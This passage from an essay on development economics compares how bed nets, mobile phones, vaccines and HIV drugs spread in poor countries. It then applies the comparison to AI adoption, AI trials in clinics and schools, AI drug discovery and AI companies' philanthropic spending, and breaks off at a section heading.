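In a more recent summary, J-PAL counts 17 studies in which even low prices discouraged families from getting preventive products. J-PAL recommends giving away the products that every household needs, and acknowledges that a government, an aid agency or a philanthropist then has to pay. For products that only some people will use, a small inconvenience can work better than a fee. In Kenya, households that had to redeem a voucher for free chlorine used it to treat their water as often as households that were given it directly. The vouchers screened out 88% of the households that would have taken the chlorine and left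 it unused.

The size of these effects varies by place and method. *Willingness-to-pay for long-lasting insecticide-treated bed nets* (2020), a study in Ghana in which people paid real money, compares its results with earlier African research. Demand fell as the price rose in every study, but estimates of what people would pay differed widely, partly because some researchers tested only low prices or surveyed only poor families.

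All these products prevent harm that may never come, so the experiments provide little evidence about goods that people want at once. Parents of a child with a high fever have an obvious reason to pay for treatment, and many Africans buy malaria drugs from private shops. Price still affects which drug they choose. The market supplied treatment, but often with older drugs that no longer worked, and the recommended drugs (ACTs) cost much more. *Price subsidies increase the use of private sector ACTs* (Morris, Ward and colleagues, 2014) reviewed subsidies for ACTs. As its title suggests, more people used them when subsidies lowered the price.

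### Mobile phones

The best case for relying on markets is the mobile phone, which people wanted at once. Mobile networks covered about 10% of Africa's population in 1999 and 60% in 2008. Aker and Mbiti note in *Mobile Phones and Economic Development in Africa* (2010) that these were the first modern telecommunications in many rural areas. In Niger, where 85% of people lived on less than $2 a day and there were two landlines per thousand people, more than 60% got mobile service, according to *Boston Review*. They bought credit on prepaid cards from roadside kiosks.

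The economist Robert Jensen measured how phones affected fishermen in Kerala, in southern India. Without phones, fishermen at sea could not find out prices, and they had time to visit only one market before the morning's trading ended, so they nearly always sold at their home beach. On 14 January 1997, 11 fishermen at Badagara found no buyers and dumped their catch, while 27 buyers within 15 kilometres were about to go home without any fish.

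Phone companies opened service along the coast in three stages between 1997 and 2000. Jensen (2007, *The Digital Provide*) surveyed 300 fishing crews every week and compared areas that had just got service with those still waiting. Once phones arrived, about a third of the crews began selling at other beaches. Before then, 5% to 8% of crews could not sell their catch on an average day. This stopped completely after phones arrived, and prices along the coast became much more similar. Crews' profits rose by about 8%, and shoppers paid about 4% less for sardines.

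A phone paid for itself in less than two months. Crews without phones gained about half as much as crews with them, because boats with phones now took their catch elsewhere when the local beach already had too many fish. Like bed nets, phones helped people who hadn't bought them, but the owner's own gain was large enough to justify the purchase. Shoppers gained little, about 0.6% of their monthly spending.

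Srinivasan and Burrell (2015), in *On the Importance of Price Information to Fishers and to Economists*, interviewed 80 people in the area's fish trade in 2012. They did not dispute Jensen's main result, but they found that earlier reforms had made it possible. Many fishermen had once depended on particular buyers. Cooperatives run by the government and by fishermen had since invested in boats and nets and organized auctions, which left crews free to sell where they liked. A phone is much less useful to a fisherman who owes his catch to one merchant. Fish also rot quickly, so price information is worth more to a fisherman than to a grain trader who can wait a week.

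### The part played by licences

The Economist (2007) concluded from Jensen's work that governments need only issue licences, set clear rules and wait. Mobile phones did need little public money, but for decades many governments did not take even these steps. State telephone companies held monopolies across most of Africa and served few people outside the cities.

By 2001, Nigeria's state telephone company had about half a million lines for more than 100 million people. That year the government auctioned mobile licences for $285 million each, and by 2008 Nigerians had about 60 million mobile subscriptions. Ethiopia kept its state monopoly and in 2010 had about 8 subscriptions per 100 people, while neighbouring Kenya, where private companies competed, had about 60. Ethiopia was also poorer, but probably not by enough to explain the difference.

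Broader studies support this. Djiofack-Zebaze and Keck (2006), in *Telecommunications Services in Africa*, found that better regulation lowered prices and widened access, and that competition between mobile companies helped. Aker and Roger, in *Mobile Phones, Markets and Firms in Sub-Saharan Africa*, describe networks that private companies built while public regulators urged them on and supervised them. Changing the rules was a deliberate act, and it cost little. Nigeria's treasury made money from it, whereas free bed nets need continued funding.

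### Earlier arrival, lighter use

Mobile phones are part of a longer trend of new technologies reaching countries faster. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, first circulated by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri in 2013 and published in 2018, covers 25 technologies in 132 countries over two centuries. It estimates each technology's adoption lag, the number of years between its invention and its arrival in a country. The average lag was more than a century for mechanized cotton spinning and steamships, about 50 years for the telephone, 15 for the mobile phone and less than ten for the internet. Poor countries used to wait much longer than rich ones, but this gap has shrunk.

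Comin and Mestieri also measured how intensively people use a technology once it has arrived, and found that the gap between Western countries and the rest has grown. For the average technology, the typical country ended up using it only a little over half as intensively as Western countries, even after adjusting for income. The differences were much smaller for the oldest technologies. In the 2013 version of their paper, Comin and Mestieri calculated that the two trends together could account for 80% of the growth in the income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820. That figure comes from a model, and low use of technology may be a result of poverty as well as a cause.

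Mobile internet fits the pattern. GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, estimated that in 2023 about 27% of people in sub-Saharan Africa used it, while another 60% lived within range of a signal but did not use it. Common reasons include the price of a smartphone and a lack of skills. Checking only whether a technology has reached a country therefore gives a much more favorable picture than counting how many people there use it.

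### Smallpox

The smallpox vaccine, introduced in 1796, was cheap and unpatented. In 1967 smallpox still infected 10 to 15 million people and killed about 2 million. Richer countries had eliminated it, mostly through public vaccination. That year WHO began an intensified campaign in the countries where it remained. Health workers searched for cases, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

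The campaign cost about $300 million, and the affected countries paid roughly two-thirds of it. The Soviet Union donated much of the vaccine. A scientist at Wyeth, a private company, had invented a forked needle that needed less vaccine per person, and Wyeth waived its royalties.

Companies could have sold the smallpox vaccine, but they had no way to charge for eradication. As cases became rare, each family had less reason to pay for protection, while ending the last few infections became more valuable to the rest of the world, which could then stop vaccinating. Smallpox was also unusually well suited to eradication because the rash made cases easy to spot, animals did not carry the disease, and one dose of vaccine protected people for years. WHO began a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955 without any of these advantages and abandoned the goal in 1969.

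### HIV drugs

In 2000, the combination of drugs that keeps people with HIV alive cost more than $10,000 per person a year. Today the standard combination costs poor countries less than $45 per person a year, and 31.6 million people worldwide were receiving treatment at the end of 2024. Market competition, activists, courts and donors all contributed.

Generic competition did the most to bring down the price. India did not then grant patents on drugs themselves, so its companies could copy them legally. In February 2001 one of them, Cipla, offered the combination to Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 a year, and brand-name companies soon cut their own prices in Africa. Cipla could make this offer only because India had chosen this patent policy, which it changed in 2005 to comply with world trade rules.

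Activists and courts helped make low-priced drugs legally available. Thirty-nine drug companies sued the South African government in 1998 over a law that would make cheaper medicines easier to import. They dropped the case in April 2001 after protests around the world. In a case brought by the Treatment Action Campaign, South Africa's Constitutional Court ordered the government in 2002 to offer pregnant women a drug that helps protect their babies from HIV. The manufacturer had already offered the drug for free, so the obstacle was the government's own policy.

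Even then, only about 50,000 of the roughly 4 million people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed the drugs were taking them in 2002, according to WHO estimates. At $350 a year, treatment still cost more than many of these people earned in several months, and they also needed tests, clinics and nurses. The number of people on treatment rose quickly only after donors created the Global Fund in 2002 and the United States launched PEPFAR in 2003.

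Donors and generic companies made each other far more effective. With $1 billion a year for drugs, a donor could treat 100,000 people at $10,000 each, 2.9 million at $350 or 22 million at $45. At first, PEPFAR bought mostly brand-name drugs. Holmes and colleagues reported in 2010 that generics rose from 15% of the HIV drugs it bought in 2005 to 89% in 2008, after the FDA set up a process to approve them. Large, steady orders gave generic makers a reason to build bigger factories and compete harder.

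The gap between invention and access has since narrowed. Lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV infection for six months, won US approval in June 2025 at a list price of about $28,000 a year. Its maker, Gilead, had already licensed six companies to make generic versions for 120 mostly poorer countries. In September 2025, two of them agreed with donors to sell it for about $40 a year from 2027. As before, market competition will keep the price low, but donors are paying to get production started.

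### After the aid cuts

The United States froze most of its foreign aid in January 2025 and closed its aid agency, USAID, that July. The cuts give some idea of which products still reach people when funding stops. WHO surveyed its offices in 108 countries that spring, and about 70% reported disruption to health services.

Preventive HIV pills are a useful comparison because they stayed cheap and most of the clinics still existed. A partial exemption from the freeze allowed American money to pay for HIV treatment, but it covered prevention pills only for pregnant or breastfeeding patients. UNAIDS, the United Nations' HIV programme, reported that the number of Nigerians starting the pills fell from about 40,000 a month to about 6,000. Later in 2025 it reported that the number of users had fallen by 38% in Uganda and 64% in Burundi. Treatment seems to have been disrupted less, probably because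 of the exemption and because patients who stop their drugs become ill.

Free drugs also depended on aid to reach people. WHO reported that the cuts in American aid had delayed 47 mass treatment campaigns against neglected tropical diseases, which were meant to reach 143 million people. Manufacturers still donated most of the medicines, including ivermectin, but the aid had paid for much of their delivery to villages.

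Nigeria responded to the cuts by adding $200 million to its health budget, and in December 2025 Kenya agreed to raise its health spending by $850 million over five years in return for $1.6 billion in American aid. Such responses make the long-run effect of the cuts hard to predict. A 2025 study in *The Lancet* forecast 14 million additional deaths by 2030, but it assumed that deep cuts would last, and it was done before anyone could know how much of the gap others would fill. Researchers may also struggle to measure what happened, because USAID had funded many of the household surveys that record child deaths.

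### What separates a phone from a bed net

Price alone does not explain why some of these products spread without aid. Millions of very poor people bought basic phones, even though a phone cost several times as much as a full-price bed net. The table compares the products on other features that seem to matter.

| Product | Does the buyer notice the benefit? | How people can pay | Trained staff needed | Who paid for most of its spread in poor countries |
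|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone | At once | Handset, then small prepaid amounts | Few | Customers |
| Bed net | Rarely, since illness is merely avoided | All at once | Few | Donors and governments |
| Deworming pills | Slowly, if at all | All at once, every few months | Some | Donors and governments |
| Smallpox vaccine | Rarely | Public campaigns gave it free | Many | Governments |
| HIV treatment | Yes, often within months | Continuous, for life | Many | Donors and governments |

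A phone owner can tell after one call whether the product works, but a mother whose child stays healthy can't tell whether the bed net was responsible. Prepaid cards let people with irregular incomes buy a little at a time, and the company doesn't have to chase debts. Kiosk owners can sell the cards without training. HIV treatment also has an obvious private benefit, but that isn't enough when a product costs too much and needs a clinic. Competition eventually solved most of the price problem.

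Companies can change some of these features themselves. M-KOPA, a company founded in Kenya, sells solar lighting systems for a deposit and then daily mobile payments of about 50 cents, and can switch a system off remotely if the customer stops paying. Many of its customers could not have bought the same equipment outright. Loans similarly helped people in India buy bed nets. A payment plan would do much less for deworming, because parents were unwilling to pay even 30 cents and most of the benefit goes to other people's children.

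## Early evidence on who benefits from AI

Chatbots have most of the features that helped mobile phones spread without aid. People can tell at once whether an answer is useful, the basic version is free, and chatbots run on phones people already own. If companies can bring any new technology to poor countries on their own, they should be able to bring chatbots.

### Use by country

Chatbots have spread very fast so far. Microsoft uses data from devices that run its software to estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI, meaning tools that produce text, images or code on request. Microsoft (2026) estimated that share at 17.8% worldwide in the first quarter of 2026. It rose to 18.8% in the second quarter, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the company's next report. The table adds earlier figures from Microsoft's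 *Global AI adoption in 2025*. The Global North consists mostly of rich countries, and the Global South of poor and middle-income ones.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points |

The gap is widening in percentage points, but people in the North have remained about 1.8 times as likely to use AI as people in the South. About one in six working-age people in the South were using it three and a half years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Comin and Mestieri estimate that the mobile phone took about 15 years just to arrive in the average country.

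The total number of users is uncertain. Microsoft's share implies about 1 billion people, while *Making AI work*, a June 2026 World Bank blog post, gives more than 3 billion a month. Counts of visits or accounts can include the same person several times, which may explain part of the difference.

Anthropic's Economic Index, which analyses samples of conversations with Claude, shows a steeper divide. In the September 2025 edition, Singapore's share of Claude use was 4.6 times its share of the world's working-age people, while India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) found that a country with 1% more income per person tends to have 0.7% more use per person. On that pattern, a country with ten times the income per person would have about five times the use per person, so use is less unequal than income.

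The gap between countries in their use of Claude has not been closing. Using data from February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that the top 20 countries' share of use, adjusted for population, had risen from 45% to 48% since its previous report. Over the same months, American states with low use continued to catch up with the others. Claude is an imperfect guide to AI in general, because coding makes up about a third of its conversations and Anthropic doesn't offer it in China. ChatGPT has a broader range of users, and *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that by May 2025 its use was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest, though from a much lower base.

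Competition helps explain the speed. In 2025 OpenAI offered Indians a free year of a paid ChatGPT plan, and Google and Perplexity gave away subscriptions through India's two largest phone networks. Andreessen predicted this, since the companies want the largest possible market. They also expect to earn money from these users later, and could withdraw the offers if they don't.

### Electricity, connections and language

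Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly 4 billion people, half the world, lack the electricity, internet connection or computing device needed to use AI. The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) reports that Microsoft also blames a lack of basic digital skills. Making a chatbot free doesn't remove these barriers. Most people in sub-Saharan Africa who don't use mobile internet already live within range of a signal, so cheaper smartphones and training would probably help them more than new phone masts.

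Language is a separate obstacle. Models learn from text, and some languages have very little digital text. In countries where most people speak such languages, including Malawi and Laos, Microsoft finds lower AI use even after adjusting for income and internet access.

Companies have a reason to fix this for some languages. In early 2026, AI use grew fastest in South Korea, Thailand and Japan, which Microsoft attributes partly to models' improvement in Asian languages. A company that improves its model's Korean attracts customers who can pay. The same work on Chichewa, Malawi's main language, would bring in very little revenue, for the same reason that no company develops the drug for disease B. Small languages do have an advantage over neglected diseases, because models carry over some of what they learn from large languages and so get a little better at small ones even when nobody is working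 on them.

### What a user count leaves out

Microsoft's measure counts someone who asked a chatbot one question the same as someone who works with it all day. It can't show whether either is better off.

*AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (Collis and Brynjolfsson, 2025) estimates the value of generative AI to its users by asking Americans how much money they would want in return for giving it up for a month. The average was $98, which comes to about $97 billion for all American users in 2024. The leading AI companies earned roughly $7 billion in the country that year, so users seem to have received more than 90% of the gain. This fits Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only a small share. However, the method undervalues the benefit to poor people, because they would accept less money to give up the same help.

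Users can also be wrong about what helps them. Anthropic found that people use Claude mostly for work, but that coursework makes up a larger share of conversations in poorer countries than in richer ones. That use may not help students learn. In a trial with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of them an ordinary chatbot while they practised maths. Their practice scores rose by 48%, but on a later exam without the chatbot they scored 17% lower than classmates who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided the harm but did not raise exam scores.

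Skill in using AI may widen the gap between early and late adopters. Anthropic compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced users' conversations succeeded 3 to 5 percentage points more often, depending on what the researchers adjusted for. Claude judged whether each conversation succeeded. Practice may explain the difference, or people who got poor results may have already stopped using Claude.

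### Trials in clinics, schools and small businesses

Trials give better evidence of benefit because they compare people who have an AI tool with similar people who don't.

Penda Health, which runs low-cost private clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI to develop AI Consult. The tool checks the electronic record during a visit and warns the clinician of possible mistakes with a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where clinicians were randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. In a sample of 5,666 visits reviewed by independent doctors, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors.

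It is less clear that patients recovered better. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance. OpenAI staff helped write the study. The software also needed a lot of human support. Many clinicians ignored its red warnings at first, and acted on more of them after Penda's managers coached them. Penda and the nonprofit PATH planned a further trial to measure patients' health directly.

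Software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays has spread more widely. WHO recommended it in 2021 as an alternative to a human reader when screening people aged 15 and over. Many of the places with the most tuberculosis have hardly any radiologists. Commercial firms such as India's Qure.ai make the software, while governments and donors pay for much of its use in poor countries. Generic HIV drugs reached patients through a similar combination of commercial production and public and donor funding.

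*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a World Bank trial of AI tutoring in Benin City, Nigeria. The researchers randomly offered secondary school pupils a six-week after-school course to practise English with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, under teachers' guidance. English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Gains were largest among girls and among pupils who were already doing well.

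The researchers equate the overall gain to between one and a half and two years of ordinary schooling. That figure is so high partly because pupils there usually learn little in a year. The other pupils got no extra lessons, so the trial measured the combined effect of teachers, computers, additional time and AI, and nobody can tell how much the AI contributed.

A cheaper programme in Ghana did at least as well. Henkel and colleagues (2024) studied about 1,000 pupils at 11 schools, some of whom used Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp, for half an hour twice a week. After eight months these pupils were ahead of the others by about 0.37 standard deviations, and the programme had cost roughly $5 per pupil. Their schools had set aside time for the sessions and supplied the phones.

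Results were worse where people used AI without this kind of support. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave an AI adviser on WhatsApp to a random subset of 640 Kenyan business owners. The adviser had no clear effect on average. Owners whose businesses had been doing well did about 15% better, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse, perhaps because the struggling owners asked about harder problems. The estimates for the two groups are rough, but they suggest that a free adviser may not mostly help those who most need advice.

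### More code, not much more software

Workers in rich countries also find that AI improves one step of a job more than the final result. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

People still have to decide what to build, check the code and fix whatever breaks. Suppose coding is 36% of the work on a release. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, each release takes 77% of the time it used to, which allows 30% more releases in the same period. So the two figures are compatible even if the extra code is good.

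Checking AI's work can become the slowest step. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their week to read everything their agents wrote. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) describes interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, where the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing jobs and workplaces around it. Such reorganization will be much harder for a rural clinic with two nurses than for a large company.

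### Jones's model of bottlenecks

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) applies the same reasoning to science. He treats research as a set of tasks and asks how fast it advances overall when AI becomes very good at some of them. That speed depends on the share of tasks AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how much the slowest tasks delay the rest.

He represents the last of these by the type of average used to combine the tasks. One very high input can raise an ordinary average without limit, but low numbers dominate a harmonic mean. The harmonic mean of two numbers is 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so if both are 1, it is 1. If one of them rises to a million, it is still just under 2. In earlier work covering hundreds of fields, Ahmadpoor and Jones found that the harmonic mean was about right for the typical field, although they studied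 teams of people, not machines.

Suppose a project takes 12 months, and a third of the time and money goes to tasks that machines already do. If AI then does those tasks instantly and for free, the project takes eight months. The laboratory can also move the saved money to the remaining tasks, raising spending on them by half. If those tasks then go 1.5 times as fast, the project takes 5.3 months, and research is 2.25 times as fast as before. The other rows of the table are calculated the same way and match Jones's formula.

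| What AI does instantly and for free | Months left | Months after moving the money | Research speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the machine tasks | 10 | 8.3 | 1.44 times |
| All machine tasks | 8 | 5.3 | 2.25 times |
| All machine tasks and a quarter of human ones | 6 | 3 | 4 times |
| All machine tasks and half of human ones | 4 | 1.3 | 9 times |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human ones | 0.8 | 0.05 | 225 times |

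Amodei predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biology into five to ten, a tenfold speed-up. In this model, that requires AI to take over slightly more than half of human researchers' tasks, however capable it is. If AI does 80% of those tasks, it needs to be only about ten times as productive as today's research machines.

Jones expects the result to vary by field. In pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, a superintelligent AI could multiply progress enormously. In drug development or particle physics, experiments make up much more of the work. For medicine, the model may overestimate the gains because it assumes that extra money speeds up the remaining tasks. A sponsor can pay to recruit patients faster but can't shorten a five-year follow-up. But the model also treats the list of tasks as fixed, and a good enough discovery might make some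 of them unnecessary.

### What will still hold medicine back

Jacob Trefethen, who oversees health research grants at Coefficient Giving, discussed AI's effect on medicine in a podcast episode with the researcher Saloni Dattani. Many of his friends in San Francisco expect AI to work out which experiments matter and cure most diseases within years. Practising scientists more often tell him that discovery isn't the main obstacle. Trefethen listed several things that slow medicine down: drugs turn out to be toxic or act on the wrong part of the body, trials are expensive, new kinds of treatment are hard to manufacture, and health systems fail to get medicines to the people who need them. It is also hard to take measurements inside a living brain or heart without doing harm.

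Trefethen thinks one person can hold both views. He is most hopeful about AI that finds new uses for old pills, because manufacturers already know how to make them very cheaply. He worries more about who will get antibodies, gene editing and organ transplants.

Trials are the most disputed item on this list. In the interview with Patel, Amodei speculated that they might take only one year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that Amodei has confused a trial's chance of success with its length. Even a drug that is certain to prevent fractures has to be tested on thousands of people, and the trial must run long enough for some of them to break a bone.

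Osteoporosis, which weakens bones, is her main example. Tests in rats predict unusually well which drugs will work, and 84% of final-stage trials succeed, compared with 58% for all diseases. Yet only two drugs are in late-stage development. A final-stage trial needs 10,000 to 16,000 patients for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

The osteoporosis example is strong, but osteoporosis is also where better prediction has the least left to offer. At $750 million a trial and an 84% success rate, each success costs about $890 million, and perfect prediction would save only $140 million. At the 58% rate, it would save more than $500 million. Better prediction could therefore do a lot for diseases in which drugs usually fail. The early record of drugs discovered with AI is mixed. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that these drugs had passed the first phase of human trials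 80% to 90% of the time, much better than usual. They had passed the second phase, the first serious test of whether a drug works, about 40% of the time, which is typical, though few had got that far.

Teslo also expects slow trials to affect which diseases benefit. She cites Budish and colleagues' finding that blood cancers, for which regulators usually accept early signs of success, attracted 112% more private research money than solid tumours. She wants regulators to accept more such signs, and to let small early trials begin after review by an ethics committee, as Australia does. AI can help to identify the signs, but somebody has to pool the data and persuade the regulator, which took 12 years for bone density in osteoporosis.

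### Mechanize's case for growth

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Medical AI isn’t the bottleneck to medical progress*, agree that AI for drug discovery will not be enough, but they think medicine is held back because "our global economy is too small". They founded Mechanize, a company that builds environments for training AI to do office work, starting with software engineering.

According to this argument, extending lives past 120 would take machines that repair cells, or whole new tissues, and faster trials of today's kinds of drug would not be enough. Making those machines or tissues would require industries that don't yet exist, able to supply advanced materials and build at the scale of molecules. Medicine usually gets such technologies from other industries. Refrigeration was developed for the food industry, and vaccines later depended on it. An MRI scanner needs liquid helium,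 superconducting magnets, sensitive radio electronics and cheap computers, so nobody could have built one in 1925, however large the medical research budget.

AI matters to Mechanize mainly because it could remove the limit on the world's workforce. It "scales like capital, yet functions like labor", so companies can manufacture more of it and put it to work. Billions of AI workers could build the missing industries, run the factories and handle the administration. The essay therefore concludes that the best way to advance medicine is to automate work in general, and that software engineering is a good place to begin. Mechanize sells products for this purpose, and the essay ends with a job advertisement, but the argument still deserves an answer on its merits.

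Their other historical example is penicillin, which Alexander Fleming discovered in 1928. They argue that it remained a curiosity until the industrial expansion of the 1940s made mass production possible. This is partly right, since manufacturing was the obstacle and other industries did help. At Oxford, Howard Florey's team purified penicillin with money from the British government and the Rockefeller Foundation, and in February 1941 they gave it to a policeman with a severe infection. He began to recover, then died after the supply ran out. Pfizer adapted methods it had developed for making acids by fermentation to produce penicillin.

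The American economy already had the tanks, chemists and corn it needed to make penicillin, so it did not have to grow first. Florey took the mould to the United States in the summer of 1941, and a government laboratory in Illinois greatly increased the yield by feeding the mould a by-product of making corn starch. The War Production Board then coordinated the manufacturers, and the government built some plants and gave tax relief on others. The armed forces wanted all the penicillin they could get. American output rose more than 300-fold between 1943 and 1945.

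Barnett and colleagues themselves credit "massive WW2-related investments". Those investments were deliberate public spending, and the part that went to penicillin combined push funding with a guaranteed buyer. In the 13 years before that, companies had made almost no use of the discovery. The MRI scanner is a better example for Mechanize, although public money helped there too. In the 1970s Fermilab, an American physics laboratory, ordered so much superconducting wire for its particle accelerator that manufacturers learned to make it in bulk.

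Growth would also raise what poor patients can pay, an effect the essay doesn't discuss. If their incomes rose tenfold, treatments for many neglected diseases would have an ordinary market. This may be the best argument for broad automation, but it works only if the growth reaches those patients, and Amodei calls rapid growth in developing countries a dream scenario that won't happen by default. Meanwhile, people are dying of malaria because they lack a bed net that costs a few dollars, and supplying one doesn't require a larger world economy.

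### Small markets and the choices of AI drug companies

Cheaper research should make some small markets profitable. Based on the antibiotic cost estimates that Evans and colleagues reproduce, a company would still have to spend about €151 million to put one drug through three phases of trials, even if AI made discovery and animal testing free and predicted perfectly which drugs would pass. A drug that would earn €200 million after manufacturing and marketing costs would become worth developing, but not one that would earn €50 million. Antibiotic trials are simpler than most, so trials for many other drugs would probably cost more.

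That leaves out many diseases of the poor. Sleeping sickness patients, for example, could never have repaid even the €55 million that DNDi spent on fexinidazole. They still need donors, though AI makes the donors' money go further.

AI drug companies have mostly chosen diseases whose treatments can be sold at a profit. Takeda paid $4 billion for a psoriasis drug that Nimbus had designed with Schrödinger's software. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, is focusing on cancer and immune disorders. Insilico Medicine's leading drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a rare scarring of the lungs for which treatments are lucrative. In a trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost some.

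Recursion, an AI company in Utah, began with rare diseases. In May 2025 it dropped drugs for two of them, along with one for a dangerous bowel infection. The programmes it kept were mostly for cancer drugs. Disappointing results explain some of these cuts, so the reasons weren't purely financial.

Dattani thinks AI could be unusually well suited to neglected and rare diseases, because many have a single cause, such as one parasite or one faulty gene, and few scientists have studied them. But AI needs data, and researchers have collected little on these patients. Dattani and Trefethen's discussion suggests that, with existing data, the largest gains will probably come elsewhere. To collect more data, somebody would have to pay to sequence and study the patients, and a company has little reason to do so if those patients could not afford the resulting drug.

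## What AI companies and their foundations now spend on benefits

AI companies and the nonprofit that controls one of them have begun to pay for some of this missing data, along with clinic software, tutoring and laboratory research. Most of the spending dates from 2026, so it is still hard to tell what the money has achieved.

### Anthropic's four areas

Anthropic's Beneficial Deployments team works on global health, life sciences, education and economic mobility. According to Anthropic's *Beneficial Deployments*, the full benefits of AI in these areas are "unlikely to emerge if left solely to the market". The team gives nonprofits, schools and governments free or discounted use of Claude and help from engineers. It also builds datasets and software that anyone can use.

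This mostly fits with Amodei's 2024 argument that market forces make many of AI's benefits inevitable. Amodei already thought that reaching the poorest countries would take a huge effort, and the team is concerned with timing and access: it wants benefits to "arrive sooner, and extend further, than they otherwise would". But in 2024 Amodei gave leverage, meaning how much difference action can make, as a reason to talk mainly about risks. Anthropic now argues that it can also make a difference to some of the benefits. Neither argument includes an estimate of what an extra dollar would achieve if spent on risks or on benefits.

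The evidence of market failure is stronger for some of the four areas than for others. Anthropic justifies its life sciences work by arguing that companies choose which drugs to develop by market size, which leaves out people with rare diseases and people who can't pay. Counts of new medicines support this. Anthropic also wants to help Americans claim government benefits, an estimated $140 billion of which goes unclaimed each year. People who need these benefits can't pay much for advice. But the economic mobility work also includes Claude for Small Business, and America's small firms already pay for software that companies compete to sell them.

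### Two partnerships with the Gates Foundation

In 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation committed $200 million over four years to the same four areas. Anthropic counted grants, usage credits and technical support towards that total. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Gates Foundation are betting $200 million* reports that the foundation supplies the grant money and designs the programmes, while Anthropic supplies credits and its engineers' time. Quartz, citing Reuters, describes the same division. Anthropic is therefore not giving $200 million in cash, and the foundation might have spent its share on global health anyway.

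Most of the money will go to health in low- and middle-income countries. Researchers will use Claude to screen possible vaccines against polio and other diseases, and to look for treatments for human papillomavirus (HPV) and preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy. The partners also want to improve the forecasts that health officials use to decide where to send treatments for malaria and tuberculosis.

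None of the three conditions chosen for drug and vaccine research is on WHO's list of neglected tropical diseases, but poor countries bear most of the harm from at least one, HPV. The cervical cancer it causes kills about 350,000 people a year, 90% of them in low- and middle-income countries. Vaccines that prevent the infection have been on sale since 2006, so the main problem for girls today is access. A new treatment could still help women who already have the virus, because the vaccines don't cure it.

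Screening is also one of the cheaper steps. The partnership averages $50 million a year across all its programmes, while human trials of a single antibiotic cost about €151 million. If Claude finds a promising treatment for a disease that mainly affects poor people, somebody else will probably have to pay for the trials.

Part of the partnership addresses the shortage of digital text in many African languages. A Gates Foundation director told Reuters that the new datasets would be open to all developers. The datasets are one of the clearer examples of something the market would not supply.

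OpenAI has a smaller arrangement with the Gates Foundation. *OpenAI and Gates Foundation Launch $50 Million AI Initiative* (Werner, 2026) describes a plan to bring AI to 1,000 African primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028, starting in Rwanda. The $50 million comes to $50,000 per clinic if all of it reaches the clinics. Some of it will have to go toward coaching clinic staff, which Penda's managers had to do in Nairobi.

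### The OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has far more assets. Its stake in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, making the foundation the largest charity in the United States by assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Almost all of this is OpenAI shares or rights to them. The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand.

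When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to AI resilience, its term for preparing society for the risks of AI. In March 2026 the foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. By comparison, it granted $7.6 million in 2024, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*, and about $41 million in 2025.

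The foundation seems to have kept to this plan. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that by early December the foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars.

Still, $1 billion is only 0.6% of the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion in assets. It is not legally a private foundation, but if it were, American law would generally require it to distribute about 5% of its assets a year, or more than $8 billion. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would last 25 years. A new charity has good reasons to start slowly, and the foundation describes its team as small and has advertised more than 20 jobs. But if AI advances as fast as OpenAI expects, money spent in the 2040s will come too late to affect how the technology arrives.

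### How the grants divide

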